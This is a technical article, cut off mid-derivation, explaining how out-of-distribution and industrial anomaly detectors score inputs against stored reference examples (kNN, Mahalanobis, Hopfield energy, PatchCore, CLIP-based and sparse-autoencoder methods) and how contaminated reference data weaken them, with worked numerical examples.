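# Out-of-distribution detection with stored reference sets, and what contaminated references do to it

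## What does it mean to compare an input with stored examples?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that come from a different source than the model's training data. Inputs from the same source as that data are called in-distribution (ID). An OOD input might be a photograph of a kind of object absent from the training pictures, or a scan of a disease that appears in none of the training scans. Many detectors store examples that their builders believe are ID, measure how closely each new input resembles them, and flag the input if the resemblance is poor. Few builders can check every example, and some of the stored examples are OOD.

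### Why a classifier needs a detector

An image classifier computes one score per class, and a function called softmax turns those scores into positive shares that add up to 100%. People usually read the largest share as the classifier's confidence. Because there is no share for "none of these", a classifier for ten kinds of animal and vehicle will still divide the full 100% among those ten classes when it is given a photograph of a house number, and it can put 99% on one of them.

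Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks behaves even worse, becoming almost certain of a class as inputs are scaled up. In a ReLU network, each unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the class scores follow a linear formula. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually stays inside a single region, where the class scores are αVx + a, with V and a fixed. The gap between the top class and the rest grows with α, so the softmax confidence approaches 100%. This happens in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have the same row in V.

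Pixel values have a maximum, so nobody can scale a photograph up forever, and Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. It still shows that confidence doesn't naturally fall as inputs get stranger.

One repair, from *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), is to give the classifier an extra class whose score outgrows the others far from the training data. Most OOD detectors leave the classifier alone and report, alongside its label, whether the input is familiar. The right response to an unfamiliar input depends on the application. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) mentions calling in a person, steering towards a safe state, or making no prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the stakes with a diagnosis system that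 mistakes an unknown disease for a known one and a self-driving car that should hand control to a human in an unknown situation.

### One image through the pipeline

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes about the simplest detector of this kind. Suppose it screens inputs to a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and someone submits a photograph of a house number.

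Before the detector scores any input, the builder runs all 50,000 training pictures through an encoder, in this case the classifier without its last layer. The encoder turns each picture into a list of 512 numbers, called its feature vector, and the builder rescales every vector to length 1. These 50,000 vectors form the reference dictionary, which other papers call a memory bank or a reference set. The house number goes through the same encoder and rescaling. The detector then computes the distance from the house number's vector to every vector in the dictionary and takes the fiftieth smallest distance as the score. This is a k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score with k = 50.

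A new picture of a frog should have many stored frog pictures close by, so that its fiftieth-nearest neighbour is near. The house number should have fewer stored pictures around it, so that its fiftieth neighbour is farther away. The method depends on the encoder placing unfamiliar pictures away from familiar ones. The builder sets a distance threshold using only ID pictures, typically so that 95% of them pass, and the detector flags any picture with a larger distance as OOD.

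This procedure doesn't check whether each dictionary entry belongs there. If a batch of house numbers had been included in the training pictures by mistake, the new house number's fifty nearest neighbours could all be close to it, and the procedure would then accept it as ordinary.

### How to grade a detector

Suppose a detector gives these distances to twenty inputs whose origin we know:

| Inputs | Distance to the dictionary |
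|---|---|
| Ten ID | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11, 15 |
| Ten OOD | 9, 10, 12, 13, 14, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 |

AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input ranks as more unusual than a random ID input. There are 100 ways to pair an OOD input with an ID input, and the OOD input has the larger distance in 93 of them, so the AUROC is 93%. Guessing gives 50%. A figure below 50% means the detector ranks the ID input as more unusual more often than not.

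FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only ten ID inputs, accepting nine would give 90%, so the detector has to accept all ten, which puts the threshold at 15. It then also accepts five OOD inputs (9, 10, 12, 13 and 14), so the FPR95 is 50% despite the high AUROC of 93%.

The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags as OOD. It is zero at a threshold of 15. If we lower the threshold to 8, the detector flags every OOD input but also flags the ID inputs at 11 and 15, which raises the false-alarm rate to 20%.

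Where anomalies are rare, many researchers prefer average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that raise an alarm. At the threshold of 8, ten of the twelve alarms are right. If there were 1,000 ID inputs instead of ten, and the same 20% were flagged, there would be 200 wrong alarms and still only ten correct ones, so precision would fall sharply while AUROC stayed the same.

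On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 29.15% for the kNN distance across five OOD collections, against 57.67% for the same network's top softmax share. OOD inputs that closely resemble the known classes are much harder to detect. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) gathered 655 photographs of this kind for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, the standard collection for image recognition. Every combination of classifier and detector they tried had an FPR95 of at least 51% on these photographs.

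Readers should be careful when comparing such figures across papers, because "false positive" has two opposite meanings in this field. If ID is the positive class, a false positive is an OOD input accepted as ID. If OOD is the positive class, it is an ID input flagged as OOD. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both meanings in use, and some papers where the meaning isn't stated. With OOD as the positive class, the threshold for the twenty inputs above must catch 95% of the OOD inputs, which again means all ten. The "FPR at 95%" is then 20% instead of 50%, even though the detector and the scores are the same.

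Most papers treat ID as the positive class, according to *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025), and so do Rozumnyi and colleagues. But *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, counts the clean inputs that trigger an alarm. Here, FPR95 refers to the share of OOD inputs accepted, and false-alarm rate refers to the share of ID inputs flagged.

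### The same design on the factory floor

Industrial anomaly detection, the search for defects in manufactured goods, uses nearly the same pipeline. The main difference is that it compares small regions of an image, called patches, because a dent may cover only a tiny part of the image. The encoder produces a separate feature vector for each patch, and the dictionary holds patches of defect-free products. *When More References Hurt* (Kalantary and Khoramdel, 2026) describes a steel-inspection system that takes 6,400 patches from one image and scores each patch by its distance to the nearest stored patch. Defect-free steel is treated as ID and defects as OOD.

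Most of the direct experiments on contaminated dictionaries come from this second field, perhaps because the two fields make different assumptions about training data. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that OOD detection and its close relatives assume entirely normal training data, while anomaly detection allows for unfiltered data with some anomalies in it. The factory results are the best evidence available, but they don't necessarily apply to OOD detection, because a scratch is a small local change in a familiar object, while an image of a house number among images of frogs shows a different kind of object.

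### Where contamination can sit

Contamination means entries in a store or calibration set that belong in the opposite category, such as defects stored as normal examples. The contamination rate is the share of such entries. Bad data can enter a detector in four places, each with its own common causes.

The reference dictionary is the obvious place for contamination to enter. Kalantary and Khoramdel describe how this happens in industry. A production line yields images cheaply, but verifying them is expensive, so someone adds a batch of unchecked images, a few of which show defects.

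Reference sets can also be contaminated in research projects. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested detectors on scanned documents, treating memos as the OOD class. But memos were also one of the model's training classes, and their examples were still in the reference set that defined ID. The detector under test had an AUROC of 32.6% because it ranked memos as more familiar than other ID documents. After Balachandran deleted memos from the training data and the reference set, its AUROC rose to 91.1%, and that of a kNN score rose from 63.4% to 92.4%. This changed both the encoder and the reference set, so the effect of each is unclear. A later experiment on CIFAR images isolated the effect of the reference set by removing the class from it without changing the encoder. A warning sign of contamination is that a method with access to the labels identifies the class almost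 perfectly while ordinary detectors do poorly. This pattern appeared in 18 of 20 contaminated settings and in none of the 20 matched clean ones.

Some detectors also keep an OOD dictionary, a second store for unfamiliar examples. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) fills this dictionary while the detector is running by adding the inputs least similar to the ID dictionary. Later inputs that resemble them score lower. An ordinary object photographed in bad light can look strange enough to be added. Ready-made OOD collections can also contain ID objects. Researchers had used Places, a collection of scenes, as OOD data for ImageNet, but one of its categories is hayfield, and hay is an ImageNet class. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from Places and found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of those they could judge.

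The data that trained the encoder can also be mislabelled. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, list inattention, mis-clicks and limited expertise among the causes. In a version of CIFAR-10 where three crowd workers labelled each image independently, the majority label is wrong for 9% of the images, and at least one of the three labels is wrong for 40%. The mislabelled images are still ID, so they can harm the detector only through the feature vectors.

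The fourth place is the calibration set, the held-out examples whose scores set the alarm threshold. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give the example of a file of legitimate financial transactions that contains a few unnoticed frauds. Even the most heavily used data has this problem. The 655 photographs in Fi-ImageNet-1k come from ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images, which OOD benchmarks treat as the ID reference. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, under the label "electric ray". The annotators could not decide whether another 980 images were ID or OOD, so the contamination rate is at least 1.3%, but its exact value is unknown.

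### Five per cent of what?

To interpret a contamination rate, we need to know whether it is a share of images or of image patches. In *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, Chae, Wang and Qin (2026) mixed 193 images of defective products into 3,629 clean ones from MVTec AD, a standard set of factory photographs, so 5% of the images were contaminated. Each image yields a grid of 28 × 28 = 784 patches, for a total of 2,996,448. Only 12,586 patches, or 0.42%, were contaminated, even though a single defective pixel was enough for a patch to count. The patch rate is lower because a typical defect touched about 65 of the 784 patches in its image, or roughly 8%, and 8% of 5% is 0.4%.

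The gap between the share of defective images and the share of contaminated patches widens when defects are smaller. In VisA, another collection of product photographs, Chae and colleagues used 457 defective images out of 9,116 (again 5%), but only 7,210 of the 7,146,944 patches (0.10%) were contaminated.

The choice of denominator can also change the figure, though by much less. Adding five defective images to every 100 clean ones makes 4.76% of the mixture defective, and some papers call that 5% as well. Most of these detectors then keep only a small subset of the patches, so the rate in the finished dictionary can differ again.

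For steel images, the contamination rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is counted in images or patches. Kalantary and Khoramdel took eight unverified images and found that 4,845 of their 51,200 patches, or 9.46%, touched a defect. If all eight images were defective, the contamination rate would be 100% by image but still 9.46% by patch.

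## How do the main detectors turn stored examples into a score?

The harm a wrong entry can do depends on how the detector uses its entries. Some detectors keep every stored vector and search for the closest ones. Others average thousands of vectors into one per class and discard the originals, which makes it impossible to identify a single wrong entry afterward. Unlike OODD, which updates its dictionary during use, all the detectors below build theirs beforehand and leave it unchanged.

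### Distance to the k-th neighbour

The kNN detector that screened the house number needs the least machinery. If v is the feature vector of a new input, ‖v‖ its length and z = v/‖v‖ the rescaled vector, the score is

r = ‖z − z(k)‖,

where z(k) is the k-th closest stored vector.

The detector barely works without the rescaling, which removes differences in length between feature vectors so that only their directions matter. When Sun and colleagues left it out on an ImageNet network, FPR95 rose from 38.47% to about 99%. The ID images in their experiments tended to have longer feature vectors than the OOD images, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point the same way. For example, two ID vectors with the same direction and lengths 10 and 14 are 4 apart, while an OOD vector of length 1 is only about 3.2 away from a stored vector of length 3 at right angles to it.

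Some papers use cosine similarity instead of distance, which makes no difference to the ranking once the vectors have length 1. For two such vectors a and b,

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b = 2 − 2cos(a, b).

The distance always falls as the cosine rises. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of 0.45, a cosine of 0.5 to a distance of 1, and a cosine of 0 to a distance of 1.41. The k-th smallest distance and the k-th largest cosine therefore belong to the same stored vector, and AUROC and FPR95 are the same whichever measure is used. Yang and colleagues used this to replace the distance search with a matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. Their detector took 10 seconds on a test where the usual kNN code took 30, although it also stored only half as many vectors.

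The k-th distance is also a rough estimate of density. If k of the n stored vectors lie within distance r of the input, then the density of ID data around it is about

k / (n · c · r^(m−1)),

where m is the number of entries in each vector and c is a constant. (The exponent is m − 1 because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere.) A distant k-th neighbour therefore means that ID data are sparse there. Sun and colleagues proved that a threshold on r gives the same decisions as the ideal classifier would, if that classifier used this density estimate and if OOD inputs fell evenly over the regions where ID data are rare. The second condition is a strong one. An OOD image that closely resembles a known class can land right in the middle of the ID data. But the method doesn't assume anything about the shape of the ID classes, and this is its main attraction.

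Sun and colleagues tested ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 on validation data and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 1,000 for ImageNet. In the density formula only the ratio k/n matters, so k should grow with the number of stored vectors, n. This also suggests that shrinking k and n together could save memory. When Sun's team kept a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors and cut k from 1,000 to 10, FPR95 changed only from 54.68% to 54.32%. Using the average distance to the k nearest vectors instead of the distance to the k-th also made little difference.

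### Class means and a shared spread

The Mahalanobis detector, which dates from 2018, stores a summary of the training data instead of the data. For each class c, the builder computes the mean μ(c) of the training vectors. The builder then computes one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes together, which records how far vectors typically stray from their class mean in each direction, and how those deviations go together. The distance from a new vector v to class c is

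d(v, c) = (v − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ(c)),

and the detector scores the input by its distance to the closest class.

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. Suppose vectors have two entries that vary independently, with variance 4 in the first and 0.25 in the second. A deviation of 2 contributes 2²/4 = 1 to the distance if it is in the first entry, but 2²/0.25 = 16 if it is in the second, where ID vectors rarely deviate that much.

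This is a very compact dictionary. With 1,000 classes and vectors of 1,024 numbers, the means and the matrix contain about 2 million numbers, compared with about 1.3 billion for a kNN dictionary of all 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures.

The compression assumes that the vectors of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and that every class's cloud has the same shape. Müller and Hein (2025) checked both assumptions in *Mahalanobis++* because the detector's performance varied oddly between networks. On NINCO, an OOD collection for ImageNet that researchers had cleaned of ID objects, the detector had an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B, a network that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly. With a less accurate network (84.5%), its FPR95 was only 31.3%.

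Vector length caused the problem here too. In a Gaussian cloud with 1,024 dimensions, all the vectors should have nearly the same length, because random variation averages out across so many directions. SwinV2-B's vectors varied far more than that, both within classes and between them. Longer vectors got larger Mahalanobis distances, whether they were ID or OOD, so the detector accepted many OOD images simply because their vectors were short. Plain black or single-colour images are an extreme case, since they produce very little activation in the network. With SwinV2-B, the detector failed on ten of 17 synthetic image types that should be easy to reject, meaning that it accepted at least 10% of the images of each of those ten types.

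Müller and Hein fix this by rescaling every vector to length 1 before computing the means, covariance matrix and distances. With SwinV2-B, this lowered the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3% and the number of failed synthetic tests from ten to zero. Their measure of how much the classes differ in shape fell from 0.26 to 0.12. Averaged over 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD collections, FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Only three networks got worse, and two of these were trained with a recipe that already produced vectors of well-behaved length.

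An older variant, relative Mahalanobis, fits one more Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring classes, and subtracts the distance to it. Rescaling also helps this variant, but less (from 41.8% to 38.9% on the same 44 networks).

### Stored patterns for the predicted class

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection based on In-Distribution Data Patterns Memorization …*, borrowed their score from Hopfield networks, a model of memory in which an input has low "energy" if it resembles a stored pattern. The classifier first predicts a class for the input. The detector then compares the input only with the stored training vectors s(1), …, s(N) of that class. Leaving aside the sign convention, the full version, Hopfield energy (HE), is

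HE = log( exp(s(1)·v) + … + exp(s(N)·v) ),

and the simplified version (SHE), which *Rectified Lagrangian for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Modern Hopfield Networks* (2025) describes as the more effective of the two, is

SHE = ( s(1)·v + … + s(N)·v ) / N.

A high value of either HE or SHE means a familiar input. One excellent match is enough for a high HE, but SHE is high only if the input resembles the class as a whole. Suppose a class has four stored vectors, and their products with the new vector are 10, 0, 0 and 0. HE is almost exactly 10, because the exponential makes the best match dominate, while SHE is 2.5. If the products are 5, 5, 5 and 5, HE drops to 6.4 and SHE rises to 5.

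The average of the products of v with the stored vectors equals the product of v with their average, so a SHE detector needs to keep only one vector per class. This makes it similar to the Mahalanobis detector, except that it has no covariance matrix and relies on the classifier's prediction to choose the class. If the classifier picks the wrong class for an ID image, the detector compares the image with the wrong class's vector.

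*Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that neither HE nor SHE rescales its vectors. Doubling the length of v doubles its SHE score, so a long vector that points roughly the right way looks more familiar. The opposite happened with SwinV2-B's Mahalanobis distances. Favoring long vectors helps if ID inputs have longer vectors, as they did for Sun and colleagues, but Müller and Hein found that this pattern doesn't hold for networks in general.

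### Dictionaries of patches

The detectors above give each image a single vector, which tends to hide a small scratch. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, a widely used detector for factory images that gives each patch of an image its own vector. PatchCore takes these vectors from the middle layers of a network trained on ImageNet, because the last layer has lost much of the local detail and specialises in telling ImageNet classes apart. It averages each patch's vector with those of its neighbours in a 3 × 3 square, to make it less sensitive to small shifts, and stores the averaged vectors for all the defect-free training images.

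To score a new image, PatchCore finds the nearest stored vector for every patch p and takes the largest of these distances:

s* = max over p of ( min over m of ‖p − m‖ ),

where m runs over the dictionary. One strange patch is enough to make the whole image anomalous, which is sensible if a single dent makes a product defective.

PatchCore then adjusts s* for how common the matching entry is. Let p* be the strangest patch, m* its nearest stored vector, and N(m*) the b stored vectors closest to m*. The final score is

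s = s* · ( 1 − exp‖p* − m*‖ / Σ exp‖p* − m‖ ),

with the sum running over the m in N(m*). If b = 3 and all three neighbours are as close to p* as m* is, the factor in brackets is 2/3. If the neighbours are much farther away, the factor approaches 1. A patch whose only good match is an isolated entry therefore gets a higher score than a patch at the same distance from a crowded part of the dictionary.

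A few hundred images produce hundreds of thousands of patches, and searching them all is slow. PatchCore therefore keeps only a coreset, a small subset chosen to represent the rest. The ideal subset would minimise the largest distance from any patch to its nearest chosen one. Finding that subset exactly is intractable, so PatchCore builds one greedily, repeatedly adding the patch farthest from those already chosen.

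Suppose there are five candidates on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and we want to keep three. If the greedy rule starts at 0, it next adds the farthest candidate, 10. The remaining candidates are 1, 2 and 3 away from their nearest chosen point, so it adds the one at 3. Every candidate is now within 1 of a chosen one. Picking three at random would miss the candidate at 10 in 40% of cases, but the greedy rule reliably includes it. This is good for covering rare but legitimate variation, and more worrying if the isolated candidate is a defect.

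On MVTec AD, PatchCore reached an image-level AUROC of 99.1% when it kept 25% of the patches and 99.0% when it kept 1%. At the best threshold, it misclassified 42 of the 1,725 test images with 25% of the patches and 49 with 1%. Scoring an image took 0.17 seconds with 1% of the patches, compared with 0.6 seconds with all of them. Most of the full set was redundant, since fewer than 30% of its patches were ever matched during testing, compared with nearly 95% of those in the 1% coreset.

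*AnomalyDINO* (Damm, Laszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) adapts the design for factories that have only one or a few reference images. Its detector uses DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels, and compares patches by cosine distance. So few images take up little memory, so the detector enlarges the dictionary with rotated copies of the references instead of shrinking it. For some products it also masks out the background, where harmless differences would raise false alarms.

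AnomalyDINO also changes how patch distances become an image score. It averages the highest 1% of them, whereas PatchCore uses the maximum. An image of 448 × 448 pixels has 1,024 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so the score is the average of about ten distances. Averaging reduces the influence of a single odd patch, which is likely when the dictionary covers so little of the normal variation, but it also dilutes a defect that covers only one or two patches. With a single reference image per product, AnomalyDINO raised the best AUROC on MVTec AD from 93.1% to 96.6%.

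### Words as references

A vision-language model such as CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. A reference dictionary can therefore store the text vector of a short phrase for each ID class, such as "a photo of a frog", and needs no pictures.

MCM, short for Maximum Concept Matching, computes the cosine between the image vector and each of the K class phrases, and puts these cosines through a softmax:

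MCM = max over i of exp(cos(i)/τ) / ( exp(cos(1)/τ) + … + exp(cos(K)/τ) ),

where the temperature τ controls how sharply the softmax separates similar values. A high value means that one class name fits the image much better than the others.

NegLabel adds a second list, of words that are far from the ID class names. If A is the sum of exp(cos/τ) over the ID phrases and B is the same sum over these negative labels, the basic score is

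NegLabel = A / (A + B).

Suppose the ID classes are "dog" and "cat", τ is 0.01, and the input is a picture of a house number. Its cosines with the two class phrases are 0.20 and 0.21. MCM gives a score of 73% because "cat" fits slightly better than "dog", even though neither fits well. Like the ordinary softmax, MCM reserves no share for "none of these". If the negative list contains a word such as "signpost" with a cosine of 0.30, NegLabel gives a score of 0.02%.

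Yang and colleagues ran both with ImageNet as the ID data and measured these FPR95 figures on four OOD collections:

| | iNaturalist (plants) | SUN (scenes) | Places (scenes) | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 30.9% | 37.6% | 44.7% | 57.8% |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% |

The negative words help most with the plant images, probably because many of the words name something close to what the images show. Both methods assume that class names describe the ID data well, which is reasonable for frogs and trucks but less so for a proprietary machine part. NegLabel also assumes that none of its negative words describe anything in the ID data.

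### Learned directions

Sparse autoencoders, small networks commonly used to interpret language models, learn a different kind of dictionary. Its entries are a long list of directions rather than examples, ideally with one recognisable visual concept per direction. The autoencoder rebuilds each feature vector as a weighted sum of just a few of these directions. To detect OOD inputs, the detector still needs a record of how ID data use the directions, which it keeps as an average for each class.

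In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) trained an autoencoder on the output of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The autoencoder expands each 768-number vector to 7,680 weights, one for each direction, and sets all but the 128 largest to zero. For each class, they averaged the weights over the training images and kept the 15% of directions with the highest averages. They found that an OOD image usually activates some of the same directions as the class the classifier mistakes it for, but with more even weights.

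Their score measures this flattening. The detector takes a new image's weights on the predicted class's top directions and rescales them to shares P(i) that add up to 1. It does the same with the class averages to get Q(i), and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of shares differ:

D = Σ P(i) · log( P(i)/Q(i) ).

For a class with shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, an ID image with shares of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 scores 0.006. An image with almost even shares of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 scores 0.23.

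In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained a separate autoencoder for each of several layers. Their detector, SAID, stores one average set of weights per class and layer, takes the cosine between the stored averages and the new image's weights, and averages the cosines over the layers. The earlier layers add information that the last one has lost. Textures and digitally corrupted images stood out most in earlier layers, and NINCO's objects in the last. Raw feature vectors from earlier layers also improved kNN, so some of SAID's advantage probably comes from using more layers rather than from the autoencoders.

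### Comparing the detectors

OpenOOD is the usual benchmark for such comparisons. With ImageNet as the ID data, it has two "near" OOD collections (SSB-hard and NINCO), whose objects are similar to ImageNet's classes, and three "far" ones (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O). The table gives results for ViT-B/16. The last row, SAID, averages the results of Karmacharya and colleagues over these five collections, and all other rows come from Oh and colleagues. Karmacharya and colleagues' FPR95 figures for kNN, Mahalanobis and SHE, averaged the same way, are within 1.2 percentage points of those in the table, so the rows should be roughly comparable.

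| Detector | What it stores | FPR95, near | FPR95, far | FPR95, all five | AUROC, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | training vectors | 70.5% | 31.9% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| SHE | class averages | 70.9% | 27.1% | 44.6% | 85.9% |
| Mahalanobis | class means, one covariance matrix | 66.1% | 30.0% | 44.4% | 87.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, plus a global mean and covariance matrix | 65.4% | 28.8% | 43.4% | 87.6% |
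| Oh and colleagues | class averages of sparse weights | 65.2% | 24.8% | 41.0% | 87.3% |
| SAID | class averages of sparse weights, for several layers | 65.8% | 20.8% | 38.8% | 88.9% |

The newer methods do better, mostly on the far collections. On the near collections, every detector still accepts about two-thirds of the OOD images or more. Mahalanobis++ would be the natural method to compare against, but Karmacharya and colleagues did not include it in their baselines, nor did Oh and colleagues in their main comparison.

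The ranking of the detectors can reverse from one network to another. Yang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier, with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Over the same five collections, their figures average to an FPR95 of 48.8% for kNN and 71.9% for Mahalanobis. Müller and Hein used a ResNet-50 with different training and 80.9% accuracy, and Mahalanobis did better on it, with 49.5% against 67.8% for kNN. For a third ResNet-50, whose training had pulled images of the same class together, they measured 47.0% for kNN and 95.5% for Mahalanobis. Rescaling the vectors lowered the Mahalanobis figure to 44.5%.

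The choice of network often matters more than the choice of score. Across Müller and Hein's 44 networks, the FPR95 of kNN ranged from 25.8% to 77.8%. On CIFAR-100, with a small ResNet-18 and far OOD collections, Yang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 82.4% for kNN and 69.4% for Mahalanobis. But when Müller and Hein tried eight CIFAR-100 networks on a mixture of near and far collections, moving from a ResNet-18 to a small vision transformer cut the FPR95 of kNN from 76.6% to 31.9%, while replacing kNN with Mahalanobis++ on the same network never lowered it by more than about 13 points. This comparison somewhat overstates the transformer's advantage, because the transformer had previously trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, and so had already seen many of the kinds of object that counted as OOD in the test.

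Some of the remaining errors come from the benchmark, because most of OpenOOD's collections contain ID objects, and correctly accepting one counts as an error. On the cleaned NINCO collection, Mahalanobis++ improved on plain Mahalanobis by 10.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 points over all five collections.

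## What does a contaminated entry do to each kind of score?

PatchCore and similar factory detectors score a patch by its distance to the single closest stored vector. If someone adds a bad vector b to the dictionary, the new score of a patch p is

min( old score, ‖p − b‖ ).

The score changes only for patches that lie closer to b than to every other entry. Suppose b comes from a scratch and the alarm threshold is 3. A new scratch at distance 1 from b and 8 from the nearest clean vector used to score 8, but now it scores 1 and passes. A dent at distance 7 from b and 6 from the nearest clean vector still scores 6. Every patch within distance 3 of b now passes, and no patch farther away changes from alarm to acceptance.

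According to *SoftPatch* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a detector with some defects in its dictionary can still catch other kinds because different kinds of defect tend to differ more from one another than from normal products. But it can miss defects like the stored ones, and PatchCore's correction for isolated entries doesn't fix this, because the correction multiplies the distance by a factor below 1, which can't raise it.

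### Waiting for the k-th neighbour

A few bad entries do much less damage when k is larger. For example, with k = 5, an OOD input might have its nearest clean entries at distances 0.80, 0.84, 0.87, 0.90 and 0.92. Bad entries are then added one at a time, at distances 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.20.

| Bad entries nearby | Distance to the fifth neighbour | Average distance to the five nearest |
|---|---|---|
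| 0 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

If c bad entries lie close to the input and c is less than k, the score becomes the distance to the (k − c)-th clean entry. With k = 5, four bad entries move the score from the fifth clean distance to the first, and a detector with a threshold of 0.60 still flags the input. A fifth bad entry makes the score drop to the distance to a bad entry. The average distance has no such sudden drop, but it starts falling with the first bad entry. Sun and colleagues found little difference between the two versions, but they didn't test contaminated dictionaries.

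Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, turned this into a general condition. They asked when nearest-neighbour scores rank all the anomalies above normal points from the dense interior of the data. If a share ε of the n data points are anomalies, their guarantee requires k/n to be larger than ε. Otherwise, if all the anomalies were at the same point, each would have at least k neighbours at distance zero.

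This condition is demanding at the values of k in use. Sun and colleagues use k = 50 for CIFAR-10, which is 0.1% of the 50,000 stored vectors, and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, which is about 0.08% of 1.28 million. Fifty nearly identical images of house numbers in the CIFAR-10 reference set would be enough to make the detector miss another one like them.

Shrinking k and the dictionary together keeps k/n the same, but the effect of bad vectors then depends partly on chance. Suppose the ImageNet dictionary contains 500 nearly identical bad vectors. When k is 1,000, there are too few of them to set the score. If the builder keeps a random 1% of the vectors and sets k to 10, about five bad vectors survive on average, but in roughly 3% of draws at least ten do, which is enough to set the score.

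### The cost of a large k

Raising k can make a detector more robust to contaminated references, but it also makes rare, valid inputs look strange. *ARES* (Goodge et al., 2022) found that a larger neighbourhood made its detector, which compares an input with its neighbours, more robust to contaminated training data. But suppose the dictionary has 30 pictures of an unusual type of truck. A new picture of that truck has 30 close neighbours, so it looks familiar with k = 5. With k = 50, its fiftieth neighbour has to be some other vehicle, and the detector may flag it.

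Thirty similar pictures of house numbers would produce the same pattern of distances, so a rule that only counts neighbours can't protect the trucks without also protecting the house numbers. In *TailedCore*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2025) call this the tail-versus-noise trade-off. The "tail" is the product types with very few training images. They argue that patches from these products are statistically equivalent to defects, since both are rare.

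A large k can also hide an isolated anomaly close to the edge of the data. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, analysed points on a line, scored by their average distance to their k nearest neighbours. If the gaps between neighbouring normal points range from L to U, a lone anomaly beyond the end of the line is sure to get the highest score only if its own gap exceeds

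U + (k − 1)(U − L)/2.

With gaps between 1 and 2, the anomaly needs a gap of more than 4 when k = 5 and more than 26.5 when k = 50. The required gap grows with k because normal points at the far end also have neighbours on only one side, so their average distances increase too.

### Averages

A single bad entry can raise the full Hopfield score (HE) much more than the simplified one (SHE). Suppose a class has 100 stored vectors, and an OOD input has a product of 2 with each of them. HE is then 6.6 and SHE is 2. If we replace one stored vector with a bad one whose product with the input is 20, HE rises to 20, while SHE, which is an average, rises only to 2.18.

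Averaging dilutes a bad entry but doesn't limit its influence. Since SHE doesn't rescale its vectors, a bad vector ten times as long has ten times the effect.

### Refitting a mean and a covariance matrix

The Mahalanobis detector also averages, but bad data change its covariance matrix as well as its means, so they change how it measures distance everywhere. To see how much, suppose a detector has a single mean and a share e of its data are copies of one bad vector. Let D² be the squared Mahalanobis distance of this vector from the clean mean, using the clean covariance matrix.

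Shifting, rotating or rescaling the axes doesn't affect Mahalanobis distances. We can therefore put the clean mean at zero, give the clean data a variance of 1 in every direction with no correlations, and place the bad vector at distance D along the first axis. Refitting on the mixture has these effects:

- The mean moves to eD on the first axis, so the bad vector is now (1 − e)D away from it.
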